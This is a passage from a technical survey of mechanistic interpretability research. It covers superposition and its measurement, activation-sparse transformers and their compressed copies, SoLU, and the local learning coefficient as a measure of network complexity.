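3. If one input is true, a neuron's sum is $1 - 1 = 0$. If both are true, it is $2 - 1 = 1$.
4. Average the group's activations to read the output. Overlapping groups add a little noise, which later steps remove by rounding.

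Merely storing which features are active takes far fewer neurons, on the order of $\log m'$ if few are active at once. The number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width.

Adler and Shavit conclude that pruning, distillation or storing weights with fewer bits can compress a network only so far before it loses abilities. A network near this limit would be heavily superposed. If we ignore constant factors, the limit for a million computed features is about 4,500 neurons, so a network at the limit would have more than 200 features per neuron.

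The bound doesn't directly show how far someone can prune a particular network. Shi and colleagues stress that it applies to a design that must handle every version of a task, and one specific version may need much less. For example, a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of $d$ features in one fixed order needs width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. The bound for arbitrary orders grows faster than $d$. Adler and Shavit's results also concern true-or-false features with few active at once, and the size of their network grows exponentially with the number active.

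### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Computing $D_i$ requires knowing each feature's direction, which researchers don't know in a real network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder instead. They calculate each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, then compute the entropy of these shares and the number of effective features $F$:

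$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of neurons, and $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. If four features have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is 2.6, because weak or rare features count for less. With two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with features ranging from almost always active to almost never. They calculated reference values from the toy models' weights, then tried to recover them using only SAEs trained on the activations. The recovered values had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. This shows that the measure can rank toy models by superposition, but not that it gives the right number of features in a language model.

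Bereska and colleagues then compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal models had about 12 effective features, although the original design used 45 dimensions. As they reduced the number of dimensions, $\psi$ rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further narrowing made the models fail instead of raising $\psi$ above 1. They suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so sharing dimensions would cause constant interference. This fits the toy model, in which narrowing a layer leads to superposition only if features are rare enough.

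Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features in Pythia-70m, the small language model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also studied, peaked in an early MLP. They report the peak as 5,600 in one place and as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in another. Either figure would mean heavy superposition, but they advise using the measure only for comparisons. SAEs of different sizes give different counts, and if the sparsity penalty is too weak, an SAE can keep splitting features as its dictionary grows.

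Results from this measure also contradicted a prediction by Elhage and colleagues. They had found that superposition made toy models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input, so they expected that training networks to resist such changes would reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training reduced the number of effective features in narrow networks and on harder tasks, but often increased it in wide networks and on easy tasks. They didn't measure whether people found any of these networks easier to understand.

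### Mixed neurons without a shortage of space

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would remain unused.

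Regularisation, including penalties that encourage sparse activity, and noise during training can both cause a neuron to represent unrelated features by chance. A penalty on activity may therefore reduce superposition but still leave some neurons with unrelated features. Widening a layer makes these chance overlaps less common but doesn't rule them out.

Dropout shows the difference between mixed neurons and superposition more clearly. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons polysemantic, because a feature spread over several neurons is better protected when dropout switches some of them off. But when Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest that spreading features out this way left less room for others. A neuron in such a network may respond to several features even though the layer represents fewer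 features than it would without dropout.

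## A transformer with eight active neurons per layer, and its compressed copy

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina studied superposition in a model trained on natural language instead of made-up features. They trained a small language model in a way that encourages each neuron to represent one feature. They then compressed one of its layers and traced where each neuron's function ended up in the compressed version.

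### Keeping eight of 8,192 neurons

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It learned to predict text from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the input pattern that activates neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. With $K=2$, for example, activations of (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). The main model uses $K=8$, so each layer's MLP output for a token is a sum of at most eight vectors.

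Only the activations are sparse. Every neuron still reads from and writes to all 256 channels, unlike the neurons in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. The limit of eight doesn't save much computation, because the model has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest.

A neuron that never reaches the top eight also stops learning, because changing its weights slightly has no effect on the output. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired, every 1,000 training steps. At the end of training, 3.5% of the main model's neurons were still inactive, compared with 22.9% in a model twice as wide.

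### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random from each model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. The score is the share it sorted correctly:

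| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with equal loss. This understates the difference, because guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.366 above chance, and the dense one 0.105.

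Narrower layers can't fully explain the lower score of the dense model with equal loss, which has 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model. The dense model with 8,192 neurons differs from the sparse model only in lacking the TopK step, yet it scored 0.199 lower. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by only 0.062, and the two intervals overlap, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity.

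The wide dense model also predicts stories better than the sparse one, so this pair doesn't meet the condition of equal performance, but the pair with equal loss does. Korznikov and colleagues report no score for a narrow model with TopK, so sparsity could still have this effect only in wide models.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also searched for the neurons behind single predictions. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit with a beam search, which keeps several promising circuits at each step instead of only the best. They scored each circuit with two ratios, $F$ and $C$. $F$, ideally 1, is the word's probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its probability in the full model.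 $C$, ideally 0, is the same ratio with the circuit's own neurons set to zero instead.

A circuit of 11 neurons reached $F=0.96$ and $C=0.20$. Some first-layer neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to hunger and to named characters. Neurons in the last three layers make verbs, especially "eat", more likely. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

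They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach $F=0.95$. The median was 12, and the range was 3 to 49.

These circuits are small partly because the model allows only eight active neurons per layer for each token. With five layers, a prompt of ten tokens can activate at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons. The circuit sizes also leave out attention heads, which keep working throughout the test. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuit sizes for a dense model, so we can't tell how much sparsity helped. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is far larger and the task was different.

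Some of the circuits are also incomplete. In six of the 15 successful cases, removing the circuit left the predicted word with more than 30% of its original probability. In the most extreme case, "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the word kept 90% of its original probability without them, so other neurons must also be able to predict it.

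### How much width sparsity costs

Allowing fewer active neurons makes the model predict text less well, and extra width can make up for this. To measure the tradeoff, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer and with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. They found that the final loss roughly follows

$$L = c \cdot M^{\alpha} \cdot K^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. The fitted values are $c = 1.696$, $\alpha = -0.038$ and $\beta = -0.015$. For the main model, with $M=32$ and $K=8$, the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, close to the actual 1.466.

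Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as either number grows. Doubling the width lowers it by 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1.0%. Suppose we cut $K$ from 64 to 8 and widen the layers from $M_1$ to $M_2$ to compensate. The loss stays the same if

$$M_1^{\alpha}\, 64^{\beta} = M_2^{\alpha}\, 8^{\beta},$$

which gives

$$\frac{M_2}{M_1} = \left(\frac{64}{8}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3.$$

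An eightfold cut in active neurons therefore needs only about 2.3 times the width, or between 1.9 and 3.0 times using values at the ends of the exponents' 95% intervals. This estimate applies only to models that are already sparse. Starting from a dense model requires a larger increase in width, because the main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and the dense model with the same loss has 1,024.

### Compressing a layer into 1,024 neurons

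Korznikov and colleagues then used the middle layer to test the idea that a dense layer is a compressed version of a wider, sparser one. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons and no TopK step to match the output of the layer's original MLP for each input. The copy's normalised squared error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

To find which neurons in the copy corresponded to an original neuron, they averaged the activation of each neuron in the copy over the tokens on which the original neuron was active. They then converted these averages into shares of their total, so averages of 3, 1 and 0 would become 75%, 25% and 0%. For a typical original neuron, about 20 of the copy's 1,024 neurons accounted for 80% of the total. For a typical neuron in the copy, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of its total.

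Each of these two numbers can be calculated from the other. If 8,192 original neurons each spread over 20 neurons in the copy, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the copy's neurons. The figure of 20 is more informative. If an original neuron's activity had spread evenly across the copy, 80% of it would cover 819 neurons instead of 20. Each original neuron is therefore represented fairly compactly, though it shares those 20 neurons with many others.

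Neuron 310 in the copy is an example. The four original neurons that contribute most to it have nothing obvious in common:

| The original neuron responds to | It makes these more likely |
|---|---|
| "own" | Parts of the body |
| "they" | Verbs |
| "together" | "again" or "in" |
| "upon" | Expressions of time |

In the original layer, each of these neurons adds its own vector to the stream. In the copy, neuron 310 has only one output vector, which it can scale up or down, so "upon" and "they" both make it push the stream in the same direction. The copy can treat the two words differently only because different neurons fire alongside neuron 310 for each word. Understanding the copy therefore requires looking at many neurons together.

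The averages show which neurons are active together, but neurons that are active together may do different jobs. Up to seven other original neurons are active at the same time, and some of the shared activity may come from them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also compared weights. For each neuron in the copy, they averaged the weight vectors of the original neurons, counting those with larger shares more heavily. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the copy's actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. (Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.) This suggests that the copy's neurons are partly blends of the original ones.

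The copy is about eight times simpler than the original layer, measured by number of neurons and weights, and it computes nearly the same function. But it is harder to read, although Korznikov and colleagues didn't run their description test on it. The nearest substitute is the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, which scored 0.605. The copy is narrower than the original and also has no limit on active neurons, so the experiment can't show how much of the mixing each change caused.

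### Narrower copies of a Gemma layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, changed only the width. They distilled an MLP with 10,240 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, into copies of the same type with equal or smaller widths. They counted an original neuron as preserved if some neuron in the copy had similar input and output weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both:

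| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons preserved | Preserved neurons per 100 neurons in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7 |

A narrow copy has fewer places for neurons, so it has to lose some. But the last column also falls, so the narrowest copy doesn't just keep the 1,280 most useful neurons and drop the rest. Its error stayed fairly low, at 15% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 2% for the widest copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the narrow copies use superposition to approximate neurons they no longer contain. The neurons that remained tended to be the most active, as the theory of superposition predicts.

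One original neuron, which responds to an opening bracket before an aside, has no counterpart with similar weights in the copy with 2,560 neurons. Several punctuation neurons in the copy together produce part of its effect. The largest contribution comes from a neuron for dashes, which also contributes to the effects of several other original neurons.

Even the copy with the original width failed to preserve 27% of the neurons, so compression isn't the only reason they disappear. Those neurons also weren't necessarily easy to interpret, since Gemma is an ordinary dense model. The Gemma experiment shows that narrowing a layer breaks up its existing units, and the TinyStories experiment shows what can happen when those units are interpretable.

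### SoLU and features hidden in weak activations

Anthropic had tried a softer form of activation sparsity four years earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's MLPs with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Raising one neuron's value therefore reduces the others' shares. If a feature uses one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged. If a feature is spread over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each value shrinks to 0.25. This encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron.

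On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored their performance. In a blind test, the researchers looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of those activations. SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% at the largest model size, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

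The normalisation also undoes much of the competition. As in Drori's pruned models, it magnifies weak signals, so both examples come out with the same overall size (leaving out that it also subtracts the average):

| Feature | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Spread over four | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

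A feature that looks negligible to someone studying the neurons can therefore have a large effect on the next layer. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blind, but its result fits the loss and recovery of performance. They concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to see by hiding others.

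They later became more pessimistic about their test as well, because it covered only strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this matters in Gemma. Its neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of learned dictionaries when the test covered only the strongest activations, but they did worse when it covered the full range.

TopK sets all but eight activations to exactly zero, so a later step can't enlarge the suppressed activations as it can with SoLU. The eight that remain can still mix features, and the description test may miss some of this mixing because it favours strong activations. For example, one neuron in the TinyStories model responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also responds, at about a tenth of its peak, to the word "that" in "One day she heard that".

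There is also a theoretical reason to expect some mixing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Anthropic trained models with only one active neuron at a time and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a network that has a single on/off neuron. The text contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the network predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

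Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. The TinyStories model's high score doesn't contradict this, because some of its neurons may still be mixed. The model's width may also help explain the score. With four neurons instead of one, the network in the example could give each feature its own neuron and make no errors. Children's stories probably contain few enough features for a model with 8,192 neurons per layer to do the same for many of them.

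### Beyond children's stories

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model trained on simple stories can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Its neurons respond to features such as loud noises, the phrase "from then on" and the lesson at the end of a story. These neurons may be easy to describe partly because the stories are simple. The researchers also trained all 35 models from the same random seed, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

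A high description score doesn't show that a model has learned anything complex. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from trained and randomly weighted transformers can get similar average scores. This is less of a concern when comparing the sparse and dense TinyStories models, because both were trained on the same stories and the sparse model matched the dense one's loss.

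Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested sparse activations on harder material. They trained transformers on records of chess games and measured how well single neurons matched facts about the board. Wider layers and sparser activations both usually helped, but the sparsest models weren't always the best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their description test at only one level of sparsity, so they could not have seen a point beyond which more sparsity made the results worse.

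In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only 64 values active in most layers' hidden states, in models with up to 24 layers. Single neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models. The largest model's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, though the researchers say that performance held up well.

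Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoided such a loss by training for longer. They put a sparse layer before every MLP in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse features did at least as well as SAE features on several interpretability tests. The largest models took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as dense models of similar ability, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimate for weight sparsity.

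Mixture-of-experts models, which companies built for efficiency, also offer evidence. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than those in dense models, especially when the model used a small share of its experts for each token. However, Herbst and colleagues chose the best neuron from any expert and tested it only on tokens that the model had sent to that expert. Part of a neuron's high score may therefore come from the routing, which had already removed many of the inputs that could have lowered the score.

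## Networks with a low local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can change before the loss rises. More degenerate networks have more of this freedom and a lower LLC. Sparsity and width, by contrast, describe only the network's current weights and neurons.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) explains why a low LLC might matter for interpretability. Many of a network's parameters don't affect its computation, and they can hide the structure of those that do. For example, two of the weight matrices in an attention head affect its output only through their product. A network with a low LLC has fewer parameters that matter, so there may be less to explain.

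### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. This region shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent with which it shrinks:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the formula leaves out a possible logarithmic factor.

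If the network has one weight and its loss is $w^2$, the region runs from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its length is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is the sum of the squares of $d$ weights, the region is a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$. The LLC is also half the parameter count in any regular model, which is one where the data determine every parameter.

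Neural networks aren't regular, as two losses with two weights each illustrate. For $a^2 + b^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $a^2b^2$ arises when a network that computes $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$ has to output zero for every input. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum is a cross made of both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below $\epsilon$ is

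$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than any power of $1/\epsilon$, so the exponent comes from the square root and $\lambda = 1/2$. The table gives the share of the square that each region covers:

| $\epsilon$ | $a^2+b^2$ | $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

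Both networks have two weights, but the second behaves as if it had one. Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards would not show this, because all the second derivatives are zero at the centre of the cross.

The LLC, $\lambda$, can also be read as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when halving an already small error (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023, *The Local Learning Coefficient*).

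Singular learning theory predicts that learning favours low values. In Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all weight settings and updates it with data, a solution with loss $L$ after $n$ examples has a cost of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and most of the probability goes to the solution with the lowest cost. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this the theory's version of the idea that learning prefers simple solutions, where simple means a lower learning coefficient and not fewer parameters. The result is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent, which is how people train networks in practice.

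### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can calculate $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly from their trained values, with one force pulling them towards low loss and another keeping them near the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the way} - \text{loss at the start}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards low loss.

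We can see why this works if we ignore the force that keeps the weights near the start. If the loss is $w^2$, the average loss along the way is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the weight adds 1/2 to the estimate. If the loss is $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the weight adds 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the method on networks without nonlinear functions, whose true learning coefficients are known. The estimates matched the true values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

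The LLC is harder to estimate for language models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the usual sampling settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they held the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the force holding them there. An LLC estimate for a large language model may therefore describe weights quite unlike the trained ones.

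### An LLC that depends on the scale of the loss

Bushnaq and colleagues think the ordinary LLC is unsuited to interpretability, for three reasons:

- It treats weight settings with equal loss as equivalent, even if they compute different functions. Two classifiers can each get 90 of 100 images right but make different mistakes.
- It is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which many trained networks never reach.
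- It describes the limit in which $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so it ignores changes that leave the function almost, but not exactly, the same.

They illustrate the third problem with a single weight and the loss

$$L(w) = c^2w^2 + w^4,$$

where $c$ is small. The two terms are equal when $w = c$, and each is then $c^4$. The behaviour therefore changes at a loss of around $c^4$:

- If $\epsilon$ is far below $c^4$, the quadratic term dominates. The region has a length of about $2\sqrt{\epsilon}/c$, and the exponent is 1/2.
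- If $\epsilon$ is far above $c^4$, the quartic term dominates. The length is about $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the exponent is 1/4.

(The paper prints the crossover as $c^{1/4}$ and the first length as $2\sqrt{\epsilon}/c^2$, but solving the equation gives the values above.)

The ordinary LLC is 1/2 however small $c$ is, because $\epsilon$ eventually falls below $c^4$. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure the exponent at a chosen scale:

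$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

With $c = 0.1$, the crossover is at about 0.0001:

| $\epsilon$ | $\lambda(\epsilon)$ | $2\lambda(\epsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

This weight counts as about half a parameter if loss differences below 0.01 are treated as noise, and as a whole one if differences of a millionth matter. Some noise of this kind is normal. Earlier researchers trained a transformer to do modular addition, and removing certain parts of it improved the loss, so an explanation of the algorithm could leave those parts out.

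To solve the other two problems, Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ to those of the trained network, with weights $\theta^*$:

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

This is zero only if the two networks agree on every training input, so classifiers that make different mistakes no longer count as equivalent. The trained network is always at a minimum, because it agrees with itself perfectly. The effective parameter count is twice the LLC of this loss at the chosen scale:

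$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\epsilon).$$

How to choose $\epsilon$ is an open problem. One suggestion is to use the typical difference between networks trained from different random starting points.

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a network with a low effective parameter count could be rewritten, without its redundant freedom, using only that many parameters. They expect the rewritten version to be easier to interpret, but they don't claim that the original network's neurons are readable.

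### A lower LLC because the network does less

In real networks, researchers can only estimate the LLC. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates it exactly for some solutions of a toy model by Elhage and colleagues. In that model, a narrow layer has to store more features than it has dimensions. The 2023 version had six features and two dimensions, with at most one feature active at a time.

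| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored as a pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| The same pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Six features stored as a hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The model has 18 parameters: two weights and a bias for each feature. Rotating all the stored directions together doesn't change the model's output, so at most 17 parameters matter. All 17 matter in the hexagon, which gives an LLC of 17/2, or 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the sixth feature's bias is negative and its weights are zero, so its output is always zero. Small changes to these three parameters have no effect, which leaves 14 that matter and an LLC of 7.

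The pentagon's lower LLC therefore means that it represents fewer features, at a higher loss. It may be slightly easier to explain, but only because it does less. This comparison doesn't meet the condition that the networks perform equally well. The pentagon also still has superposition, since it stores five features in two dimensions.

The solution in the middle row stores the same five features in the same directions as the plain pentagon. It differs only in always outputting 1/12, the sixth feature's average value, instead of zero for that feature. This makes it only slightly harder to understand, but its LLC is as high as the hexagon's. Because the output is above zero, small changes to the three parameters that were idle in the plain pentagon now affect it, so all three add to the LLC. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters, not how many features the network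 represents.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLC during training. When the loss dropped suddenly, the LLC tended to jump. Networks started with simple, inaccurate solutions and moved to more complex, accurate ones. A low LLC can therefore be a sign that a network hasn't learned much yet.

### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

A fairer test compares solutions with the same loss. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

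- **Equal-Count** accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nested** also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

The rules differ on strings such as "))((", which Equal-Count accepts and Nested rejects. The researchers left all such strings out of training, then used them to test which rule each network had learned.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control the choice by changing the LLCs. In theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is favoured by odds of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the LLCs. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to one, ignoring constant factors.

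They first measured how giving each training string more weight would change the LLC of networks that had learned one rule or the other. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other and, counting from the start, closing brackets outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the string as the reverse. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule is right.

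Wang and Murfet then made two new training sets, each with many more strings of one kind, and trained 100 new networks on each of the three sets. A network that follows Nested perfectly rejects all of the test strings, and one that follows Equal-Count rejects none:

| Training data | Change in the LLC of already trained networks | Test strings rejected by new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31% |
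| More "almost nested" strings | Up for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Down for both, but more for Nested | 50% |

The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of Nested, as planned, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count but instead lowered the LLC of Nested, which still shifted the new networks towards Nested. The results fit the theory, although the added strings might also have influenced gradient descent in ways unrelated to the LLC.

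Wang and Murfet judged success by how the new networks treated the test strings, so their results don't show whether the algorithm with the lower LLC was easier to understand. Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, which the theory would explain by a lower LLC. Equal-Count is also the shorter rule to state, but a network that learns a short rule isn't necessarily easy to read.

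Li and colleagues found that some of the networks that learned Nested had attention heads that separated the positions where closing brackets were ahead from the other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed Nested, so someone could predict how a network would treat the unfamiliar strings from its attention on familiar ones. But the heads were misleading about the mechanism. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier token, networks with the most common type of these heads followed Nested better than before, which showed that the heads had been interfering with the rule they seemed to carry out.

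Neither study compared LLCs with a measure of interpretability, but the first half of the Patterning experiment shows that a network's LLC can change while everything someone could learn from its weights stays the same. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of the same trained networks on three datasets, and the values differed because the LLC depends on the data as well as the network.

Which rule counts as simpler may also depend on the architecture. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made Equal-Count more common in networks with one or three layers but made Nested more common in networks with two layers.

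### Same LLC, scrambled channels

A more general objection follows from the definition of the LLC rather than from experiments. Two networks can compute the same function and have the same LLC even though only one of them has readable channels.

Take a transformer whose residual stream is $h$, and choose any invertible matrix $M$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $M$, so that the stream becomes $Mh$. Then multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by the inverse of $M$. Each layer now receives

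$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh,$$

exactly as before, so the network's outputs don't change. (If the network normalises the stream by its root mean square, $M$ has to be a rotation, which leaves the divisor the same.)

The LLC doesn't change either. The procedure maps each weight setting of the old network to one setting of the new network with the same loss. This map is linear and invertible, so it multiplies every volume by the same constant $k$. A volume of $C\epsilon^\lambda$ becomes $kC\epsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent is still $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of variables. They regard this as a strength, because two models that are essentially the same should have the same complexity.

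But the channels can change completely. Suppose channel 1 carries feature A and channel 2 carries feature B. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the channels carry

$$\frac{A-B}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A+B}{\sqrt{2}},$$

so both respond to both features. With thousands of channels, a random rotation would spread every feature over nearly all of them. In a weight-sparse transformer with no limit on active channels, it would also replace most of the zeros with small nonzero weights. A circuit with nine edges could then need thousands.

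When Bau and colleagues rotated an image classifier's units in a similar way, the number of concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. The rotation leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it.

The objection applies to residual channels and other units that have no nonlinear function of their own. Rotating the neurons inside an MLP would usually change what the network computes.

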